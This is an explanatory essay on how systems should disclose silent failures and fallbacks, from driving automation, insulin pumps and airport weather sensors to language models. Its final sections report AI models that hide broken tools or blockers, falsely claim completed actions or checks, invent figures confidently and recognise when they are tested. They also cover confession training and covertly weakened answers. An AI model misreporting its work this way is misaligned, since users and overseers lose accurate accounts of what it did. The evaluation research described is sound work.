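Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, compared takeovers with and without an alert in a driving simulator, and also varied how critical the situation was. Without an alert, drivers took over later on average, but the delay was too small to matter much in practice. They then drove clearly less safely, coming closer to a collision and accelerating or braking more sharply. The alert's effect depended on how critical the situation was, and criticality affected the takeover more than the alert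 did.

Measuring only response times would have missed most of that harm. Drivers without an alert reacted almost as soon as those who got one, presumably because they could see that something was wrong, but they had to work out what had happened while already correcting it.

Other studies have tested silent failures without comparing them with announced ones. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), drivers watched a simulated car follow a bend for 15 seconds at a time. Partway through, the researchers added a constant steering error, which varied between trials from negligible to urgent. Drivers took over before the end in 85.6% of trials. In many of the others, the error was probably too mild to need correction in the time available, and the car left the road in only 0.25% of all trials.

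Drivers took longer to respond to slower failures. For every extra second before the car would have left its lane, they waited about 0.64 seconds longer, and their safety margin grew by 0.36 seconds. When the car would have left the lane after 4.7 seconds, drivers in the fitted model took over after about 2.7 seconds on average, with 2.0 seconds to spare. Listening for letters in a stream of speech reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds.

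Responses also varied a great deal. About 61% of the variation was between responses by the same driver and 35% was between drivers, so a driver who usually reacts in good time will sometimes react late. Allowing for this variation, Mole and colleagues' model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures, even though nearly everyone in the experiment stayed on the road.

DEKRA's *Automated driving* reports tests in which far more drivers failed. DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, worked with psychologists at the Technical University of Dresden. Among drivers doing a task on a tablet, between 58% and 89% failed to take over successfully after what DEKRA calls a "silent alarm", depending on the situation. Among drivers with no other task, 24% to 61% failed. More than 60% of this second group failed when the car drove over a stop line, and more than 30% when it drifted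 out of its lane.

DEKRA also describes a test in which the car slowly drifted into the oncoming lane while drivers did something else. None took control safely in time, and only six took over a little late. Most did not recognize the drift as dangerous, and it had little effect on their heart rate variability, which the researchers used as a sign of stress.

These results are hard to compare with Mole and colleagues' because the tests counted success differently. Expectation probably explains part of the gap. Mole and colleagues' drivers knew their job was to catch errors, and they met one every 15 seconds. Real outages are rare, so people have little practice spotting them and little reason to watch for them. Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, likewise found slower responses and more lane departures when drivers had another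 task during a silent failure.

An alert can also go unseen. Mole and colleagues point out that a warning icon outside the driver's field of view amounts to a silent failure. In a test-track study for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, the most effective requests to take over included a nonvisual signal. If a weather service puts the notice only on its web page, many readers will miss it because they get the number from a phone widget.

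When a forecast degrades silently, the user is likely to take longer to notice than a driver would. A driver can look at the road and see the car drifting, but the contractor at the building site can't see that a 9% chance of rain comes from old radar images, and may learn of the failure only when it rains. A late notice does more harm in the car, though, because a driver may have two seconds to respond while the contractor has an hour.

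### Trust and reliance

Warnings also affect how much people rely on a system afterwards. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), each driver completed four simulated trips in light and heavy traffic. On every trip the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and on half the trips a warning message then told the driver to brake. After excluding invalid sessions, the researchers had usable data from 50 of 72 volunteers.

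Drivers rated the system after each trip, and their ratings depended more on whether it had warned them than on traffic. Their trust in automated driving fell over the session, especially in its reliability and its handling of complex situations. By the end, every driver had experienced both silent and flagged failures, so the fall can't be attributed to the silent ones. Before the test, 90% of drivers at least slightly agreed that they could resume control if needed.

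*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared a silent fault with a conspicuous one. In the silent case, the car overtook another vehicle while its turn signals failed to appear on the displays. In the other, the dashboard screen showed a ransomware message with the driver's name and a demand for £200. The car kept driving normally and never issued a takeover request.

Nine of 33 drivers took control after the ransomware message, compared with six of 32 after the silent fault, a difference that was not statistically significant. But more drivers went back to a word puzzle after the silent fault (32, compared with 24 after the message), and that difference was significant. A conspicuous failure therefore made people less willing to look away from the road. It could also provoke a harmful reaction, as one driver took over after seeing the message and crashed about four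 seconds after it appeared. Since the two faults differed in almost every respect, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of adding a notice to the same fault.

A system can't warn people about a failure it hasn't detected, but it can show them what it has detected and what it plans to do. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested such displays with 48 drivers in a simulator. Some saw boxes around the people, vehicles and signs the car had detected. Others saw its planned path, both displays or neither. The car gave no warning when it failed, but the displays could reveal the problem, since a pedestrian might have no box or the path might run through a hazard.

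All the failures were silent, so the study compared only kinds of background information. The boxes did most to improve drivers' situational awareness, which was associated with better takeovers. The planned path did more to build trust. This is a reason to be cautious about judging a display by how much people trust it, because the most trusted version was not the one that best helped drivers notice what the car had missed. The evidence is fairly thin, with about 12 drivers for each display, half in simulated daylight and half at night.

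A rain service could offer something similar by showing the radar image and the time it was taken beside the forecast. An attentive reader might then notice that the image was four hours old, even if the service's own check had failed to detect it. Most readers would probably not look, and some would not know that the image's age mattered.

Stating the system's uncertainty might also help, but these experiments give little evidence about how that changes reliance. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off the display to avoid overloading drivers. Bondi and colleagues told people only whether the model had deferred, and they suggest finer information about its uncertainty might help. Their results are one reason to test this carefully, since people relied on the model most when they were unsure themselves. A hesitant reader might also rely on a stated 60%, even if the model had lost the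 input behind it.

### The burden of alerts

Every notice takes up someone's attention. In the Serengeti project, Bondi and colleagues set the model to defer on only about 1% of pictures. They estimated that this would leave people about 1,000 pictures a month to check, which would take at most three hours, compared with 302 hours to check every picture. Deferring more often would have gained some accuracy but left people with more work.

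Slightly more than half the alarms from the failure check described earlier were false. If the rain service announced an outage after every alarm, readers would often find that the radar had been working, and some would stop taking the notices seriously.

Ignoring a notice can even be the sensible choice. In the contractor's example, covering the site now costs 20, while waiting costs 2 plus an expected 13.3 once the restored forecast arrives. If it doesn't arrive, the contractor still has to spend 20 on covering the site. When the forecast arrives on time with probability h, the expected cost of waiting is

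2 + 13.3h + 20(1 − h) = 22 − 6.7h.

Waiting is worthwhile only if h is above 0.3. If waiting costs 5 instead of 2, h has to be above 0.75. If a service regularly promises a better forecast within the hour and doesn't deliver it, readers with tight schedules will learn to act at once.

Insulin pumps are an everyday example of a flagged fallback. A *hybrid closed-loop* pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background supply of insulin every few minutes, while the user enters the carbohydrates in each meal. If the sensor fails, the pump can return to preset doses, which serve as the reference forecast, and alert the user.

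*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, a trial of two insulins, counted how often one such pump left automatic mode. Over both insulins there were 1,194 exits:

- 359 followed a long period of high glucose.
- 338 came after the pump had delivered at its upper or lower limit for too long. Before these exits it ran for up to an hour and a half on a fallback rate called "safe basal".
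- 171 happened because users turned automatic mode off, and 9 because they suspended the pump.
- 317 had no identified cause.

Users therefore chose about one in seven exits themselves. The counts don't include their reasons, and a user who turns off automatic mode for an afternoon has not stopped using the pump for good. The counts also don't list sensor failures separately, but they do show that a fallback can be routine for users even when broken sensors cause few of the exits.

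Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, describes a ten-year-old whose pump kept glucose steadier than before over 14 days, but whose caregiver had to intervene on 12 of the nights. Pressure on the sensor made its readings inaccurate, and the pump stopped insulin in response. Glucose then rose too high, and the caregiver had to make 18 manual corrections. The repeated alarms produced signs of *alarm fatigue*, in which people respond less to alarms because they hear so many.

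The pump first degraded silently when it acted on a plausible but wrong reading. The effects of that error then set off alarms, which added to the caregiver's work without identifying the cause. One child's case can't show how common this is, but the review *Advancements in Insulin Pumps* also lists alarm fatigue among the burdens of these systems. Manufacturers have tried to reduce it, and *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* names fewer alarms as an improvement in a later pump from the same maker.

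This favors fixing a sensor that fails every night before adding another alarm, and reserving alerts for changes the user can act on. It doesn't favor silent fallback, because a person whose pump has stopped adjusting insulin needs to know.

### Testing an announced average

None of these experiments replaced a failed prediction with a reference forecast and told only some people where the forecast came from. The climate maps come closest, but no input had failed, and the researchers asked people what the colors meant rather than what they would do about them.

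Bondi and colleagues could have made such a comparison by showing some participants the base rate when the model deferred. Participants would have learned little from it, because half of the 80 pictures contained an animal. In the project's full test set, 54% of deferred pictures were empty, a rate barely more useful than a coin toss for guessing whether one is empty. About 70% of camera pictures in general were empty, but that average includes pictures the model didn't defer on.

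The contractor's decision would make a better test. Every participant would see a 30% chance of rain and could either cover the site or pay to wait an hour. Half would also learn that the radar was down, that 30% was the yearly average and that the service expected the radar back within the hour. If 20% of people waited without the notice and 40% waited with it, the researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

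The same people could then see a dark cloud like the one described earlier. Those who knew the 30% was only an average should raise their estimate much more than the others. Two more groups, one shown the failed model's own figure and one shown no figure, would also test silent degradation and abstention. Alarm fatigue would not show up in a single session, so the researchers would have to repeat the task over several months, with outages about as rare as real ones.

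## What the notice should say

Until someone runs that experiment, a service has to base its wording on what readers need for their decisions. They need to know that the service has switched to a substitute forecast, which input failed, what the new figure is, how much less accurate it is than the normal forecast, and when normal forecasts should return.

### A poor notice and a good one

On the morning after the radar feed stopped, the rain service could print 29% in the usual place and add a line at the foot of the page:

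> Some data sources are temporarily unavailable. Forecast accuracy may be affected.

This is true, but it would suit almost any fault on almost any day. A better notice would sit directly beside the number:

> It rains here on about 29% of days in a year. We are showing that average instead of today's forecast until our radar feed, which stopped at 2:00 a.m., returns. With radar, our forecast is usually close to either 9% or 68%. We expect the feed back by 7:00 a.m. and will publish a new forecast then.

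The poor notice refers to "some data sources", which could mean just one of forty rain gauges. The good notice names the radar, so readers with another radar app know to open it, and readers who see a dark cloud know that the 29% doesn't account for it. It also explains the average as a count of days, so readers are less likely to take it as a promise of average rain.

The two usual figures help readers decide whether to wait, because they show how far the forecast may move once the radar is back. Few readers could use the lost accuracy stated as a Brier score of 0.20 instead of 0.13.

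"May be affected" doesn't tell users how large the error could be. The British NHS calculator *Calculate your heart age* has a similar weakness. Users can leave out their blood pressure and cholesterol, and before they start they see a warning that the results "may be less accurate", with no indication of whether that means one year or ten.

If the service knows which way the substitute is likely to be wrong, the notice should include that too. QRISK3, which British doctors use, estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. One of its inputs is how much the patient's blood pressure varies between readings. People commonly leave this input blank in the online calculator, which then counts the variation as zero, according to Primary Care IT's *QRISK3 Calculation in EMIS*, a help page for a version built into medical-records software. Zero is the most favorable value,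 so a useful notice would warn that the score is probably too low.

The service can use its own repair records to estimate when the normal forecast will return. The National Weather Service's *ASOS Maintenance* (2025) sets repair limits for automated weather stations according to the airport and the type of fault. The limit for a safety-related failure is 24 or 36 hours, and technicians are supposed to meet the limits at least 95% of the time. A monitoring center uses the same categories to project when each station will be working again. A service with no basis for an estimate should say so and give the time of its next update.

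A good notice also gives the time when the last usable image arrived, because readers need to know how old the data are. The official start of the outage may be later. Under the National Weather Service's rules, an outage begins when the monitoring center learns of it and opens a ticket, which is a fair way to judge a repair crew.

### On the forecast or on a status page

A status page can include an outage's history and technical details, but only people who think to look will see it. *Revise Processes, Procedures, and Reporting Capabilities for Automated Weather Systems*, from the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a case in which a warning never reached the people who needed it.

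On February 15, 2019, a private pilot who was not qualified to fly on instruments diverted toward the airport at Ely, Nevada. The automated station there reported nine miles of visibility and light snow. Witnesses on the ground later described heavy snow and visibility of a quarter to half a mile. The pilot couldn't see the runway, and the plane hit rising ground, killing both people aboard.

The visibility sensor had been unreliable for weeks, and staff had suspected it, but pilots had no way to know that. US pilots check separate bulletins, called NOTAMs, for equipment problems. At the time, the rules for this type of station allowed a NOTAM only if the whole report or the air-pressure setting was missing, or if the date or time was wrong, so a faulty visibility sensor did not qualify.

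The NTSB recommended changing that rule. It also recommended letting forecasters switch off a sensor they distrust, so that the report shows the value as missing. The second change seems more valuable, because pilots see the gap in the report they are already reading. By 2025 the National Weather Service's instruction allowed forecast offices to disable such sensors.

An average would have been a poor substitute at Ely. Visibility there is presumably good on most days, so the average would have been close to the false nine miles. Pilots read the figure as a current measurement, so "missing" is the right entry when a service can no longer measure visibility.

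For a forecast, the short notice belongs beside the number wherever the number appears, with a link to the status page for details. A phone widget has room for "29% (average, radar down)".

### Which switches need a warning

A service can record every switch to the reference forecast but alert users only when the switch could change a decision. This is hard to judge, because a switch that makes little difference on average can still change one person's decision.

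Guidance from NHS Health Check (2021), England's program of checks for people aged 40 to 74, covers what to tell patients when a risk score is missing inputs. The score, QRISK3, uses seven inputs that the previous version didn't, including migraine, severe mental illness and steroid prescriptions. Staff who do the checks outside a doctor's office often can't see those records, so they may leave the new inputs out. The guidance calls the result a "limited QRISK3 score" and asks staff to explain that it may change once the patient's doctor has the data.

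Few people change risk category between the two versions. The new version moves 0.5% of people who scored below 10% on the old one to 10% or more, and 2.4% of those who scored 10% or more to below 10%. But the guidance describes a 58-year-old man with severe mental illness who takes antipsychotic medication. He scores 9.1% on the old version and 10.4% on the new one. Because 10% separates low from higher risk, the missing information could determine whether he gets treatment.

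A calculator could compute the score twice, using the lowest and highest plausible values for the blank. If both results fall on the same side of 10%, a small note is enough. Otherwise, the warning should be prominent. The rain service can't do the same because its readers' thresholds are unknown, so it should always show the notice when a yearly average has replaced the whole forecast.

Another option is to give no estimate when an important input is missing. According to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions*, its heart-risk calculator does this if any of 11 required inputs is missing. Three other inputs are optional, and the calculator has equations that work without them. This keeps invented values out of the score, but a patient who hasn't had a kidney test gets no score.

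Some designers would leave minor substitutions unannounced. In its guidance on AI systems that fall back to another method, Microsoft notes that users may not notice a small difference. If they would notice, Microsoft advises designers to consider whether to tell them, particularly when the stakes are high. It also warns that frequent, noticeable fallbacks disrupt people's use of the system.

Similarly, when a sensor fails at a US airport, a weather observer can enter a replacement value. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules for observers, *Surface Weather Observing* (2020), describe such edits as "transparent to the users", meaning that users don't see them. This often does no harm, because a backup instrument or a trained person may be as accurate as the sensor.

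But whether users would notice is the wrong test, since the contractor's best choice depended on where the 30% came from, and the number looked the same either way. The operator may also misjudge what is minor. If an airport has no working wind instrument, the observer estimates the wind from its effects, such as moving leaves and smoke, and enters the estimate as if an instrument had measured it. A pilot may not care, but a researcher later using those reports to test a wind forecast would want to leave the estimates out. A service can reasonably skip the visible notice when the substitute is about as good as the original, but it should still mark the substitution in the data.

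### Showing the suspect figure

The rain service should keep the failed model's 9% off its main page, even though some readers will want to see it, because a notice did not fully offset the effect of an unreliable prediction in the wildlife-photo experiment. Giving two numbers can also confuse people later. QRISK3 can calculate one score with blood-pressure variation set to zero and another with an estimate of it, and Primary Care IT warns that using both may cause confusion in the patient's records.

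Specialists can get the 9% from the data feed, under its own label and with the time of the last image. If the service only suspects a failure, it should weigh the 9% against the 29% itself rather than show readers both figures. Weighing them requires knowing how likely the failure is, and the service has a better idea of that than readers do.

### Flags that programs can read

Many users of a forecast are programs, which can't act on a sentence of explanation. They need a flag, a separate field with a fixed meaning. For the rain service, the record might look like this:

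| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 29% |
| Source | Yearly average |
| Failed input | Radar |
| Last good radar image | 2:00 a.m. |
| Expected return | 7:00 a.m. |
| Substitute expires | 7:00 a.m. |

Australia's market data include a source code of this kind, which is how an outsider could reconstruct the March 2025 outage.

Airport weather reports use codes to flag sensors that are out. Under FAA rules, an automated station adds PNO when the rain gauge is out, TSNO when lightning detection is out, and FZRANO when the freezing-rain sensor is out. The report leaves out hourly rainfall when no rain has fallen, so without PNO a broken gauge would look like a dry hour.

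A dollar sign at the end of the report means that the station has detected a need for maintenance. It doesn't identify the fault, and the FAA warns that stations don't detect every problem. Stations can also send TSNO, the code for missing thunderstorm information, without a dollar sign, and the National Weather Service added a rule for this case in 2025. Users of those reports could see what was missing, but a repair center that watched only for dollar signs would have had no alert. Generating both flags from the same record of the fault would avoid this.

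A shared vocabulary helps programs interpret flags from different stations. The National Weather Service's *SensorStatus*, an online list of such terms, is available in several machine-readable formats, but its register is now marked as retired. Archived flags should therefore include the version of the list they use.

The notice should also flag every figure calculated from the substitute. At Ely, the station's software used visibility to grade the snowfall and to decide when to issue special reports. The false visibility of nine miles therefore also led it to report light snow, and the station sent no special report in the half hour before the crash. A flag on the visibility alone would not have warned users that "light snow" was unreliable too.

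Flags are easily lost when forecasts are averaged. Suppose a dashboard shows a 30% average chance of rain across five districts, based on figures of 10%, 10%, 70%, 30% and 30%. If the last two are fallbacks, the dashboard should also show that two of the five figures are yearly averages, since nobody can tell that from the 30%. Another model that takes the forecast as an input should get the flag too, so that it can switch to a version that doesn't rely on the radar.

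In a large system, flagging an average whenever any input has failed would flag nearly every average. The FAA order handles this with a cutoff in its rules for ice totals, a feature that was still awaiting a software update in 2020. If the freezing-rain sensor is out for more than 25% of the period, the report gives the total as missing. Otherwise, it gives a number. If ice builds up steadily and the software doesn't fill the gap, a report for an hour with a 15-minute outage would show 0.03 inches when 0.04 had built up. Users would learn more if the report also gave the share of missing data beside the total.

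Medical software can show a notice to the doctor calculating a score without saving it for later readers. Cegedim Healthcare, which makes software for doctors, describes a calculator for ASSIGN, Scotland's heart-risk score. If a test result is missing, the doctor can click a "Mean" button to use the average for the patient's age and sex. That doctor knows about the substitution, but the software doesn't save the average in the patient's record. The QRISK3 tool explains its blood-pressure estimate on screen, but the records system doesn't save the explanation, so Primary Care IT suggests pasting it into the notes. NHS Health Check acknowledges that no record code exists for a limited score. A doctor who later finds only a percentage can't tell how much of it came from the patient's own data.

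An old program may ignore a new flag. To prevent this, the service could leave the usual field empty and publish the average in a different one. A well-written program would then stop or alert someone, but a badly written one might treat the blank as zero, as the online heart calculator does with blood-pressure variation. The service should test this with its main users before choosing.

### Logging, recovery and drills

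The log should record when the last good input arrived, when the service detected the failure, when it switched to the reference forecast, when the notice appeared and when the service switched back to the model. The gaps between these times show whether detection, the decision or the notice caused the delay. The clocks also have to be right. The NTSB examined records for 97 automated stations of a type the FAA oversees, and 17 had clocks that were wrong by ten minutes or more.

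Someone should compare the input with an independent source before closing the log entry. At Ely, a technician checked the station remotely after the first complaint, found no failure flag and cleared the errors. The repair came 37 days after that complaint. Under the 2025 National Weather Service instruction, a sensor that seems wrong but produces no error code gets the lowest repair priority, with a limit of 120 hours. An undetected error can do more harm than a gap, so staff need to disable the sensor well before that limit.

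A substitute can stay in use after the failure ends. For example, if an airport observer enters the current weather by hand, the station keeps reporting that entry until someone resets the sensor. An expiry time prevents this by requiring the service to renew the substitute or remove it.

When the radar returns, the service should say so on every channel that showed the 29%: "Radar is back. The chance of rain today is now 68%. The earlier 29% was the yearly average." The archive should keep both figures, because some readers acted on the 29%.

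A drill can test whether people notice the warning. The service shouldn't run one on its public page, since it would have to withhold a good forecast and falsely report that the radar was down. It can instead recruit volunteers and show them a replay of a past outage among ordinary bulletins. It would include the warning for only half of them, then ask them all where the 29% came from.

Suppose 40% of the 50 people who saw the notice identify the figure as an average, and 10% of the 50 who didn't see it guess correctly. The notice then informed about 30% of readers, give or take 16 percentage points. Volunteers probably read more carefully than the public, so the service should also question some ordinary users after a real outage.

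Engineers should test the programs too. They can send a flagged record through a copy of the whole system and check whether the flag reaches the phone widget, the dashboard and the archive. They should then repeat the test with an old radar image under a new time stamp, because the first test starts with the failure already flagged and so doesn't check whether the service can detect one.

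## Language models that lose an input or are replaced by a weaker model

When the rain service loses its radar, the worst it can publish is a wrong percentage, but a language model that loses an input can fill the gap with almost any text that fits. Suppose a tenant uploads her lease to a chatbot and asks how much notice she has to give before moving out. The upload fails, and the chatbot answers "60 days, under clause 14". Many leases have such a clause, so the answer looks just like one taken from the document.

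The rain service can fall back to the yearly average, but the tenant's question has no agreed equivalent. A survey of leases in her city might find that most require 30 or 60 days' notice, and a model may have learned a rough version of this from its training text. A flagged fallback would then read, "I couldn't open your lease. Many leases require 30 or 60 days' notice, but yours may differ." Unlike the 29%, that general answer has no record of how often it is right. If she had asked for the figure in the third row of a spreadsheet, no average would make sense.

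Abstaining is therefore a better choice here than it was for rain, because the tenant has the missing input herself. If she sees "the file didn't open, please send it again", she can resend it in a minute and get the real answer.

Detection is often easier too. A rain model can't detect that its clear-sky data is four hours old, but a language model usually receives an error message or a prompt with no image. The failure is often in the reporting. Some losses are still hard to detect, such as when an upload drops the last ten pages without any sign that they existed.

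Readers can't rely on an answer's tone to judge whether it is sound. In tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, chemists found that Mythos 5 presented derived quantities with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, interpolated them or invented them. The chemists could tell the difference only by working the quantities out again.

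### Tests that take an input away

The simplest test removes an input and counts how often the model answers anyway. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported such a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It removed all the images, which is an extreme case, and its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

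In health conversations, information can be missing because patients leave it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-5.4 asked for missing context much less often, which OpenAI lists among the model's main weaknesses. Readers could not have identified this weakness from the scores alone. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower on the full set (62.6% against 63.3%) but higher on the set's "consensus" criteria (96.6% against 94.5%), partly because it answered more precisely when it had enough information.

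A chatbot can request a missing fact, just as a forecaster can wait for the radar. If a patient asks about a dose without mentioning kidney disease, a chatbot that doesn't request more information will probably answer for a typical patient. It has then fallen back to an average without telling the patient, who may never learn that their kidney disease mattered.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported testing GPT-6 Astra on tasks that normally require a web search, but with a broken search tool. OpenAI counted how often the final message failed to mention that the tool was broken. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. In a related test on coding tasks, Sol made four times as many misleading statements, including false claims about tool access, completed actions or checks. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the results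 are useful for comparing the two models but not for estimating how often users encounter the problem.

A more realistic comparison used 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn, had Sol and Astra each write that turn, and used another model to flag bad behavior. Minor flags typically cover faults such as overstating confidence or success. They appeared in 19.5% of tasks with Sol and 13.6% with Astra. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories flagged less often with Astra.

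The next release partly reversed the trend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, which calls these "known obstacles", meaning that the models had noticed the problems but left them out of their reports.

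Better models are not reliably better at reporting missing inputs, so a company that builds on them should repeat its own tests at every upgrade. OpenAI regularly includes such tests in its safety reports. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) lists tests named "Broken Search Tool" and "Blocker Deception", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes "Blocker Deception" again.

Unlike a weather model, a language model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested, so one that reports a missing file during a test may not do so as reliably in real use. In the comparison on staff tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra.

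### Instructions and scoring

The quickest remedy is to tell the model to report obstacles. OpenAI added such instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and found that they substantially reduced the omissions in GPT-6.2. OpenAI's own products also include standard instructions against deceptive behavior. It left these out when it ran the broken-search and coding tests on GPT-6 Astra, so users of those products should see fewer such failures than the tests suggest. A company that builds its own product directly on the model has to write equivalent instructions and check that they work.

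Another remedy is to change what training rewards. OpenAI has found that some datasets reward guessing confidently more than admitting uncertainty. Suppose a question about a missing chart has four possible answers. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, while "I can't see the chart" earns nothing.

Deducting k points for a wrong answer changes this. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering beats abstaining only when

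p − k(1 − p) > 0, which is the same as p > k / (1 + k).

With k = 1, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%, and with k = 3, only when it is above 75%. This is the reject rule again, with a penalty of 1/(1 + k) for withholding an answer. With k = 1, the blind guess now has an expected score of −0.5, so abstaining is better.

That penalty discourages wild guesses, but it doesn't stop a model from implying that it read the lease. Suppose 80% of leases in the tenant's city ask for 60 days. Even with k = 3, answering "60 days" has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, although the model never opened her lease. A test therefore needs a separate mark for acknowledging that the file is missing. It also needs cases with intact files, or a model could get full marks by always reporting a failed upload.

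The arithmetic shows what a score rewards, but not how much training on that score would improve a model. The fall from 86.7% to 9% in the missing-image test doesn't measure that improvement, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the operator can request a second output, the *confession*, after the model has answered. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

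Training rewards the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities, but rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault in the confession never lowers the reward for the answer, so a model that made up clause 14 gains nothing in training by failing to admit it.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model then marked the requirement as not met.

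OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on datasets designed to provoke misbehavior, such as inventing facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates that rate over all cases, including those where the model broke no instruction. If the model broke instructions in 40% of cases, about one violation in nine would have gone unreported.

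Another experiment used a weak judge that the model could fool. During training, the model's answers scored higher with this judge but lower with a stronger one. Its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak judge scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that the judge will accept. The experiments were small, and OpenAI calls them a proof of concept.

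Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. So when an input is missing, a confession could include an error message that the answer left out, which is the fault OpenAI found in GPT-6.2, but not ten pages that vanished from an upload without a trace. A confession would help the tenant only if the chatbot's operator requested it and passed it on to her.

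### A model that can leave the baseline alone

Designers can give a language model a defined fallback. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at Georgia Tech and Google, did this for forecasts of numerical series such as prices or demand. *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* describes their method, PostTime. TimesFM-2.5, a general-purpose forecasting model, makes a baseline forecast from past numbers alone. Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, then reads news, calendar information and other text, and either revises the baseline or leaves it unchanged.

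The baseline is hard to improve because it is already much more accurate than a simple reference forecast. Its average absolute error on the series used in training was 79% of the error of seasonal repetition. The researchers asked eight language models to revise the baseline without special training, and only GPT-5 improved it, by less than 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the squared error almost thirteenfold.

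To train the small model, the researchers had another language model write five revised forecasts for each example without seeing the outcome. All five beat the baseline in 35% of examples, and none did in 29%. When none did, the training example gave the unchanged baseline as the correct response, with a statement that the text did not support a reliable revision.

The table shows how the choice of training examples affected the squared error, expressed as a multiple of the error from seasonal repetition. The last column gives the error that only the worst 1% of forecasts exceeded.

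| Forecast | Average | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.729 | 2.616 |
| Trained only where at least four of five revisions helped | – | 3.704 |
| Trained wherever at least one revision helped | 0.665 | 1.808 |
| Same, plus examples of keeping the baseline | 0.650 | 1.742 |

A model trained only on the easy cases made worse blunders than the baseline. Adding the ambiguous cases, where some revisions helped and others hurt, provided most of the protection. The examples of falling back improved both figures by a further 2% and 4%.

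A second stage of training rewarded the model according to its absolute error relative to the baseline's. A perfect forecast earned 1, one that matched the baseline's error earned 0.5, and one with at least twice the baseline's error earned 0. This reward is a skill score for each case, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because it can't go below 0, a revision with ten times the baseline's error earned the same reward as one with twice the baseline's error.

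The finished model kept the baseline in 21.8% of cases on familiar series and 17.5% on unfamiliar series, which it had not trained on, down from about 23% for both before the second stage. Falling back less often did no harm on average, since the squared error on unfamiliar series fell from 0.623 to 0.597, compared with 0.673 for the baseline alone.

The model tended to fall back when the text contained less useful information. In those cases, the closest event mentioned in the text was 21 days away on average, compared with 15 days when the model revised the forecast. The series had also been smoother, which gives less reason to expect a sudden change.

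These results cover weak, stale or irrelevant text, but not missing text. A direct test would delete the text and check that the model leaves the baseline unchanged every time. Liu and colleagues' design would also need a second fallback for errors in the past values, because those errors make the baseline wrong too. The design already solves part of the problem of telling users, because a program can compare the final forecast with the baseline and label whether it was changed, without relying on the language model's output for that information.

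### When the model itself is replaced

Users can also lose the model they chose, even if every file and tool works. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system that sends remaining questions to a smaller "mini" version once a user reaches a usage limit. The mini model's performance can be measured, so a short label is enough to tell users roughly what they are getting. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a kind of model weakening that had no label.

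Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable, but with extra safeguards. Flagged requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and users saw a notice. At launch, Fable 5 still answered requests related to frontier AI development, but Anthropic deliberately limited its effectiveness. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

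A safeguard, not a failed input, led Anthropic's systems to weaken the answers on purpose. For the user, the result resembled silent degradation. The label on each answer was accurate, because Fable 5 still wrote it, but readers had reason to take it for Fable 5's best work.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. That is rare overall, but perhaps not for those organizations. The measure would have affected up to 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, but at most 1% if they were heavy users who sent 3%.

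Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from open-source developers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Some concerned the secrecy. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the covert limits "secret sabotage" and argued that they strengthened the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. *Behold Mythos!* also quotes Ball objecting specifically to worse performance "without telling the user".

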